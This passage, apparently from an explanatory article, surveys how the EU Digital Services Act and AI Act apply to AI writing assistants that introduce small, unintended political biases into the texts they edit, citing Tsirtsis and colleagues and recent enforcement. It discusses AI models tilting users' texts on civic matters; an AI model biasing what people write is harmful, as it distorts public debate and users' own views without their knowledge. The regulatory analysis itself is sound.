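| Digital Services Act, risk assessment | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, among others, and undergo independent audits | 2023 |
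| Digital Services Act, data access | They must give approved researchers data for studying these risks | 2023, with detailed rules since October 2025 |
| AI Act, manipulation | Nobody may use manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 |

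Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that small, unintended biases in edited text remain legal. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence elections or voting, but a writing assistant has no such purpose. The Act requires AI-generated text to be disclosed only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The documentation rules don't clearly require a provider to test whether its model biases the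 texts it edits.

The ban on manipulation doesn't fill this gap, because it requires significant harm, which would be very hard to show for a tilt of one point. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Anthropic's compliance programme covers the code. But the code is concerned with strategic attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour, not accidental tilts.

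Tsirtsis and colleagues make a weaker argument about the Digital Services Act. They doubt that judges would count a biased edit as a systemic risk, since it need not be false or illegal. But the Act lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections separately from illegal content, and it covers risks that arise from the design of a service. The larger difficulty is that a regulator would have to show that the bias affects public debate, and nobody has yet measured that effect on a real platform.

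Researchers need the platforms' data to measure it. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that platforms have withdrawn from a separate commitment to fund an independent body for data access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data. The provider of a stand-alone assistant doesn't have to give such access unless the Commission designates the assistant as a very large platform or search engine.
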